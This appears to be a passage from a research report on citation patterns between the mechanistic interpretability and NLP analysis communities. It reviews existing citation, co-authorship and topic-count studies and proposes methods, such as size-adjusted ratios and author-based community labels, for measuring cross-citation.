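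Interpretability papers make up about 7% of the papers with official track labels but supply 37.1% of the citations to interpretability work, roughly five times what the track's size would predict. Any small field gets most of its citations from elsewhere unless it is almost completely closed. The appendix places interpretability around the middle of the tracks by share of citations from inside the track, so it was not unusually open or insular. Interest from other tracks varied. Interpretability papers made up 11.2% of the large language models track's references to papers with official track labels, but only 1.3% of the sentiment analysis track's.

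### What the citing papers did with the findings

Semantic Scholar labels some citations by purpose, as background, use of a method, or comparison of results. These labels roughly distinguish mentioning a work from using it. Influential interpretability papers were cited mostly as background, then for their methods, and least often to compare results. The most cited papers in other areas were cited mainly for methods, which is unsurprising because many of them introduced popular datasets and models.

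Semantic Scholar also flags citations that appear to have strongly influenced the citing paper. The team collected 456 papers from outside interpretability with a flagged citation to one of the ten most cited interpretability papers, and coded their themes by hand. More than a third proposed a new method. Some of these methods used the stereotype datasets to reduce bias, and others chose examples for a prompt by drawing on an analysis of why such examples help. These papers did build on interpretability work, but the team selected them for strong influence, so the proportion is weak evidence about ordinary citations.

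Interpretability research looks less influential among the 50 most cited papers outside the field. These papers often cite interpretability work, but 28 have no flagged citation to any of it. The study concluded that the most influential NLP work mentions interpretability findings but is not driven by them.

The survey, which ran from March to June 2024, showed more influence than the citation data. Of the 138 respondents, 61% did not work on interpretability. Of these, 60% said interpretability research gave them research ideas, and 65% said it changed their view of what models can and can't do. Only nine of the 138 said it had no effect on their work. Most respondents thought NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without interpretability, but not that progress would have been impossible. Those who worked on interpretability or read a lot of it rated its contribution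 lower than the others did.

Respondents chose to take part, and 41% were doctoral students, while only five were full professors. People who find interpretability useless had little reason to complete a 12-minute questionnaire about it, so the answers are better evidence of how interpretability influences people already interested in it than of how many such people there are.

Survey respondents named 29 papers more than once as influences on their work. Probing was a theme in seven of these papers (24%) and mechanistic interpretability in five (17%), so NLP researchers were using both kinds of work by early 2024. The paper also cites Anthropic's term "residual stream" and Geva's description of feedforward layers as metaphors that changed how people think about models.

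The 2024 study called its findings "very positive", but Mosbach and Geva have since interpreted them less favorably. In May 2026, they joined Orgad, Naomi Saphra, Sarah Wiegreffe, Fazl Barez and others in a position paper calling for interpretability research that leads to practical decisions. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites the 2024 study as evidence that the influence of interpretability is mostly conceptual, and that most citations don't credit it with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. The prevalence of background citations supports the later reading, although the new methods show that conceptual influence can still have practical results.

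### Why the graph cannot show whether the separation narrowed

The track label does not distinguish NLP researchers from members of the mechanistic interpretability community. If one of each publishes in the interpretability track and one cites the other, the study counts a citation within the track, just as it does when one probing specialist cites another. The 37.1% could therefore stay the same even if the two communities started or stopped reading each other's work.

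The survey has the same problem. One question asked how often respondents used concepts from interpretability, and included probing, the residual stream, induction heads and causal interventions among its examples. Someone who uses only probing and someone who uses only induction heads could both answer "often". Nobody outside the team can tell these two respondents apart, because the team promised not to release the full responses.

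The data also cover the wrong period for comparing citations before and after the complaints, most of which date from 2023. The starting set ends with EMNLP in December of that year. Some citing papers are from 2024, but that is too soon for a change in reading habits to show up in many published papers.

The choice of conferences matters most. In their limitations section, Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge leaving out BlackboxNLP, *Transactions of the ACL*, and the machine learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They also left out LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Anthropic's posts. A work from any of these places can still enter the graph if it cites or is cited by an ACL or EMNLP paper and Semantic Scholar has a record of it, but the graph then includes only its links to papers from those two conferences.

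Only two of the ten works on the checklist, Voita's study of attention heads and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, appeared at ACL or EMNLP. Both date from 2019, before the interpretability track existed, so none of the ten carries an official interpretability label. The graph can show how often ACL and EMNLP authors cited the other eight, but not whether Anthropic's researchers did, which was the point of the complaint.

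The authors thought that a starting set of 477 interpretability papers was large enough to represent broader trends within NLP, which is reasonable for their question. A larger sample from the same conferences would not help in studying the separation between the communities, because the missing citations are between papers published elsewhere.

### Extending the public data

Mosbach and colleagues released their code and data, so another team could extend the graph. That team would first add starting papers from BlackboxNLP, the journals, the machine learning conferences, and the labs' own websites. It would have to handle forum posts separately, by collecting their links and matching them to papers, since the posts often cite by hyperlink and an academic search engine may not index them.

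The second change would replace the track label with a community label. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers by their lead authors' background, but the graph as described stores only each paper's title, abstract and venue. The new team would need to add author names and classify the authors by hand, at least for a sample. Training a classifier on abstracts would be quicker but risky, because NLP researchers now use the word "mechanistic" too.

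With those labels, the team could count the citations between communities each year and use the purpose labels to separate background mentions from uses of a method. A proper cross-citation measure would also have to account for the size of each community.

Extending the period would take more work than downloading new records, because the official tracks came from a different kind of source almost every year and the team would need to find them again for 2024 and 2025. The team should also reconsider dropping each conference's special theme track. That made sense when the themes had little to do with interpretability, but ACL's *Main Conference* page gives the 2026 theme as "Explainability of NLP Models", so dropping that track would remove some of the year's most relevant papers.

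Newer reference lists are also slightly less reliable. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined more than 17,000 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025, including workshop papers, and found almost 300 with at least one reference to a work that doesn't exist. Half of those papers were at EMNLP 2025. They make up under 2% of the papers examined, so the invented references would barely affect a total. They could matter for a short list of works like the checklist, because a program that matches titles loosely might mistake an invented reference for a citation of a real paper.

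## Other counts, and how cross-citation could be measured

No published study seems to have directly counted the citations between the mechanistic interpretability community and the NLP analysis tradition. The citation graph by Mosbach's team comes closest in subject, but its track labels don't distinguish the two. Other researchers have counted related things, such as citations between a different pair of fields, joint authorship, or the number of papers on each topic. Their work is useful mainly as a guide to how to make the missing count and what might go wrong.

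### A citation count for two other fields

The best example to follow is *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) by Sebastian Gehrmann, who had worked on the gender bias study with Vig. The paper makes a similar complaint about two other groups that do nearly the same job. Some researchers build reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training so that it learns to produce better ones. Others build evaluation metrics, which score outputs to measure how good a system is.

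Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, which gave about 10,000 references per field per year. A cited paper counted as metrics research if its title or abstract contained "metric" or "metrics", and as reward model research if either contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy". Fewer than 10% of the references were to the other field. Almost 40% of the references in reward model papers were to their own field, compared with 15 to 20% in metrics papers. The pattern barely changed over the five years.

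Gehrmann also tested whether the separation did any harm. A paper introducing a reward model benchmark had concluded that hard translation examples called for more sophisticated methods, but it hadn't tested any existing translation metric. Gehrmann ran a small metric from 2022. For translations from English into Chinese, it picked the better of two versions 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. It was about level with the best language model for English into German, but clearly worse for translations into English. An older tool could therefore do part of a job that newer researchers thought required new methods, which is the kind of evidence the sceptical commenter had asked Stephen Casper for in 2023.

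The citation count relies on keywords, which can misclassify papers because an abstract can mention a metric without being about metrics. The count also has no baseline. A share of 9% would show neglect if metrics papers made up 30% of what reward model researchers could reasonably cite, but strong interest if they made up 3%.

### Who writes papers together

The dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is better known. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured it through joint authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, picked out candidates using lists of safety and ethics keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers. They classed authors as "safety" or "ethics" if all the keywords in their papers came from one list, and as "mixed" otherwise.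 Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were within a camp.

Roytburg and Miller avoided citation data because citations are noisy, run in one direction, and are an imperfect sign that anyone absorbed the cited ideas. They argued that coauthoring a paper shows full engagement with someone else's research.

The study's headline figure of 83.1% depends on how it treats mixed authors, who do both safety and ethics work. They make up 51% of the network but don't seem to be counted as a separate group. The study reports that 73.5% of safety authors' ties and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties stay within their camp. At those rates, for every 100 ties between the camps there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1%, stay within a camp. Because these two groups alone produce the headline figure, the calculation must either omit mixed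 authors or assign them to a camp.

In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute over 85% of the connections between the safety and ethics camps to 5% of papers. Their results table instead reports that the 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. In most co-authorship networks, a few people with many co-authors connect the rest, so this concentration is weak evidence of a divide. The same caution applies to the handful of people, including Geiger, Wiegreffe and Belinkov, who link the interpretability workshops.

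Another of their results has a more informative baseline. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author were within five steps of each other in the network, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But even fewer pairs of ethics authors were that close (15.0%), so some of the distance between the two groups comes from ethics researchers having sparser networks.

This design would need new labels to work for the two interpretability communities. "Interpretability" and "mechanistic interpretability" are both on the safety list, so a probing paper from ACL and a circuits paper from a safety lab would probably be put in the same group. Joint authorship can also exaggerate contact. *Open Problems* has 29 authors, so it would create 406 ties between pairs of people, although its effect on citations to older NLP work is hard to see.

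### Counting papers by topic

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argued that explainability researchers had produced many methods but few clear definitions or tests. To support this, they had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three machine learning conferences, and then about a smaller set from ACL and the computer vision conference CVPR. Two of the questions are relevant here: whether a paper was primarily about mechanistic interpretability, and whether it compared its approach with existing methods.

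| Conference | Mechanistic interpretability | Compares with existing methods |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | 8% | 82% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 18% | 74% |
| ICLR 2024 | 20% | 70% |
| ICML 2024 | 17% | 74% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 23% | 69% |
| ICLR 2025 | 30% | 77% |
| CVPR 2025 | 8% | 65% |
| ACL 2025 | 27% | 64% |

By 2025, mechanistic interpretability made up nearly as large a share of the explainability papers at ACL, the main NLP conference, as at ICLR. This fits other signs that NLP researchers had adopted the subject, or at least its name. However, the ACL share may be based on very few papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they identified 108 relevant papers at ACL, but most of their ACL percentages are consistent with a total of 56, which would mean 15 papers were mechanistic. They also checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand, and agreed with 88% of them.

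The last column can't show whether researchers tested the other community's methods. A team that compares a new sparse autoencoder only with last year's would count as comparing with existing methods, even if it never tried a probe. A follow-up question about who developed each baseline would be much more useful.

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) also used a language model to label 2,009 papers on interpreting models that process text. Of the 1,495 papers from NLP and computer science, which the survey merged, 167 (11.2%) were mechanistic and 168 were about probing. Of the 514 papers from other fields, such as medicine, psychology and neuroscience, only 9 (1.8%) were mechanistic and 32 (6.2%) were about probing. These other fields do not include the safety community. Researchers who apply language models in these fields therefore seldom study the models' components,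 though neuroscientists do use probing, mostly to compare a model's activations with brain activity.

The nearly equal totals for mechanistic and probing papers are weak evidence that NLP has two communities of similar size. Calderon and Reichart defined "mechanistic" by technique and included activation patching, so the gender bias study by Vig's team would probably qualify. They also gave each paper only one main label, which hides a lot of overlap. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on what language models know about syntax, counts 140 papers as mechanistic, and the most common methods in those papers are probing and tests of behaviour.

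### Comparing citations with what chance would produce

A direct measure would start by assigning papers to communities and counting the references in each direction, which gives each community's cross-citation share. To judge whether the share is low, we need to know how large it would be if authors cited without regard to community. In the simplest version, this is the other community's share of the literature that the authors could have cited:

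ratio = cross-citation share ÷ other community's share of the citable literature

A ratio of 1 means that authors cite the other community as often as its size would predict, and a ratio of 0.5 means that they cite it half as often. The figures below are invented.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| References in mechanistic interpretability papers | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Of these, references to NLP analysis papers | 50 | 160 |
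| Cross-citation share | 5% | 4% |
| NLP analysis papers as a share of the citable literature | 10% | 5% |
| Ratio | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The number of references to the other community more than tripled, while their share fell and the ratio rose. Authors with no preference would have made 100 references to NLP analysis in year one and 200 in year two. The actual counts were 50 and 160, so the second year was much closer to what we would expect without a preference. The ratio is more useful for checking whether researchers ignore the other community, and the share for judging whether newcomers will come across the older NLP work. A typical reference list in year two gives newcomers slightly less chance of finding that work.

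Social scientists use a similar measure, the Coleman index:

h = (q − w) ÷ (1 − w)

Here q is the share of references that go to the authors' own group, and w is that group's share of all papers. If the literature contains only two groups, the ratio above is 1 − h. The index for the example falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

Adjusting for size can reverse which of two groups looks more inward-looking. *Homophily and Long-Run Integration in Social Networks* (2012) applies the index to ten classes of papers, counting only the citations modeled as random. One class contained 32% of all papers and sent 49% of these citations to its own papers. Another contained only 2% of all papers and sent 43% to its own. The smaller class had the lower share of internal citations but the higher index, 0.42 compared with 0.26.

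The two directions need separate results because the 2023 complaint was about only one of them. Suppose 400 of 2,000 references in NLP papers were to mechanistic interpretability work, but only 20 of 2,000 references in mechanistic papers were to NLP work. The combined share would be 10.5%, which could look like a healthy exchange even though NLP researchers were reading mechanistic work and getting little attention in return.

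Any estimate would also need a margin of error calculated from whole papers, not single references. The 50 references in year one might come from 50 papers, or from five papers with long background sections. If they came from five, a slightly different sample of papers could change the result a lot.

### What authors could reasonably have cited

The size of the citable literature is the hardest number in the table to justify. Counting every paper equally assumes that an obscure workshop paper is as likely to be cited as a famous one. If NLP analysis papers were 10% of the literature but received 20% of everyone else's citations, the ratio in year one would be 0.25 instead of 0.5.

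Researchers who study gender and citations have faced the same problem. *Quantifying gendered citation imbalance in computer science conferences* (2024) compares real citations with two artificial versions. One draws the cited papers at random, and the other preserves how often authors cite across conference ranks, countries and research topics. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) adds a third version, which comes closest to the real pattern, in which a few papers receive many citations.

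A baseline that matched interpretability papers by topic would be fairer than a random one, because a team should not look insular for leaving out work on unrelated topics. But topic matching can also hide the separation it should help measure. If papers on "superposition" and papers on "disentanglement" get different topic labels, the baseline will treat the lack of citations between them as normal. The topics would have to reflect what researchers did rather than the words they used. Matching by conference would be even worse, because separate venues are part of why the communities separated.

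A paper's age also affects how often it is cited. Mosbach and colleagues mention a 2023 study that found most papers NLP researchers cite are less than five years old. By 2025, six of the ten works on this report's checklist were older than that. If they are cited less, their age could be the reason, so a fair count would include recent NLP analysis papers and compare older ones with mechanistic interpretability papers of the same age.

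Another approach compares one field's citations with those of other fields, without estimating the citable literature. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) examined about 77,000 NLP papers and compared the share of citations going to each field with the average share from 23 fields. Psychology was among the fields outside computer science that NLP researchers cited most, yet its share of their citations was 5 percentage points below the 23-field average.

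Here, the natural comparison groups would be researchers who interpret image models, or machine learning researchers in general. If mechanistic interpretability papers cite NLP analysis less often than other machine learning papers on similar topics, the newer community has a problem of its own, beyond the general neglect that Saphra found at ICML 2020.

### Deciding who belongs to which community

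All of these calculations depend on the labels. Assigning them by keyword would have worked tolerably in 2021, but not since NLP researchers adopted the word "mechanistic", as Saphra and Wiegreffe describe.

An analyst could instead use software to find clusters of papers that cite one another heavily. This does not require defining the communities in advance, and it can show how research areas merge or split over time. But it is a circular test of whether the communities are separate, because the software draws boundaries where citations are scarce. There would be few citations between the clusters even if the clusters did not correspond to the two communities.

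Labelling people is better, and if the labels are based on their networks and early careers, as in Saphra and Wiegreffe, a new buzzword doesn't change the result. An analyst could fix each author's label using publications from before 2023, when most of the complaints were made, and then follow the same people through later years. Newcomers would need a separate rule, perhaps based on their training programme or first co-authors. Two people should label a sample independently, because if they can't apply the rule consistently, a small difference between years won't be reliable.

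Some authors will belong to both communities however careful the rule is. In the study of safety and ethics, 18% of all authors were mixed, but 51% of those with at least two papers were, since every further paper gives an author another chance to use both sets of keywords. The people who publish most are therefore the hardest to place. When a paper belonged to several fields, Wahle and colleagues gave one citation to each field. That is reasonable for broad fields, but here it would count a single reference as both staying inside a community and leaving it.

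A safer method is to report a range. Suppose mechanistic papers contain 1,000 references, of which 50 go to papers by NLP researchers and another 40 to papers by people who belong to both groups. The cross-citation share is then 5% to 9%, depending on whether the 40 count. If the ranges for two consecutive years overlap, the data don't establish that the share changed. The analyst should also remove references where the two papers share an author, so that Belinkov citing his own work doesn't count as contact between communities.

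### Forum posts

Leaving out forum posts would remove much of the mechanistic interpretability community's early work, and therefore much of the behaviour that NLP researchers complained about. It could also create a false trend. A team that wrote posts in 2022 and conference papers in 2025 might cite more prior work only because reviewers expect a related-work section.

The existing studies draw on different sources. Roytburg and Miller used only conference proceedings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, also compared safety with ethics, but they added preprints from the websites of 35 labs and researchers because recent safety work often appears outside peer review. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI research system that draws on about 13,000 studies of mechanisms inside models, including some research blogs that academic databases don't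 index. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's Web of Science search returned only 23 publications for 2024. The two figures cover different periods and use different definitions, but an analyst who relied on Web of Science would miss most of the community.

The larger collection could be a good starting point, but it is organised by topic, so someone would still have to label the communities. Posts would also need their own rules, because their links aren't equivalent to a paper's references. A post may link to a paper in passing, repeat the same link several times or have no reference list. Many posts later become papers, so the analyst would have to match the versions to avoid counting the same work twice. The simplest solution is to calculate separate results for posts and papers, and to compare posts only with earlier posts and papers only with earlier papers.

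### Papers cited through surveys

Surveys cause a different problem, because an author may cite Ferrando's primer in place of the older papers it covers. A direct count would then include no references to the older NLP work, or one reference to a 2024 survey if the primer counts as an NLP paper. Either way, the count would miss that the author found the older work through the primer.

Crediting a paper with every work cited by the surveys it cites would overcorrect. Anyone who cited the primer would get credit for eight of the ten works on the checklist, even if they had read only its description of a transformer. A better method would be to count surveys separately and see whether citations to them rise as citations to the original papers fall. That pattern would suggest that surveys were replacing the original papers in reference lists, although it couldn't show what anyone had learned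 from the surveys.

To find that out, somebody has to read the citing papers, or have a language model read them and check its work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did this for nearly all of their 3,555 papers. Their language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 for how far it engaged with the other field: 1 if it never addressed the field, 2 if it cited it only in passing, 3 if it discussed its positions, and 4 if it made it the central topic. They combined this with a second score for how far each paper integrated the two fields' ideas, and classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the other field may have been irrelevant to many of those papers.

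An interpretability version could reserve the top score for papers that use the other community's work instead of only mentioning it. It could also leave out papers to which the older work is irrelevant. A team that learned about control tasks from a survey and then ran them would score highly even if it never cited Hewitt and Liang.
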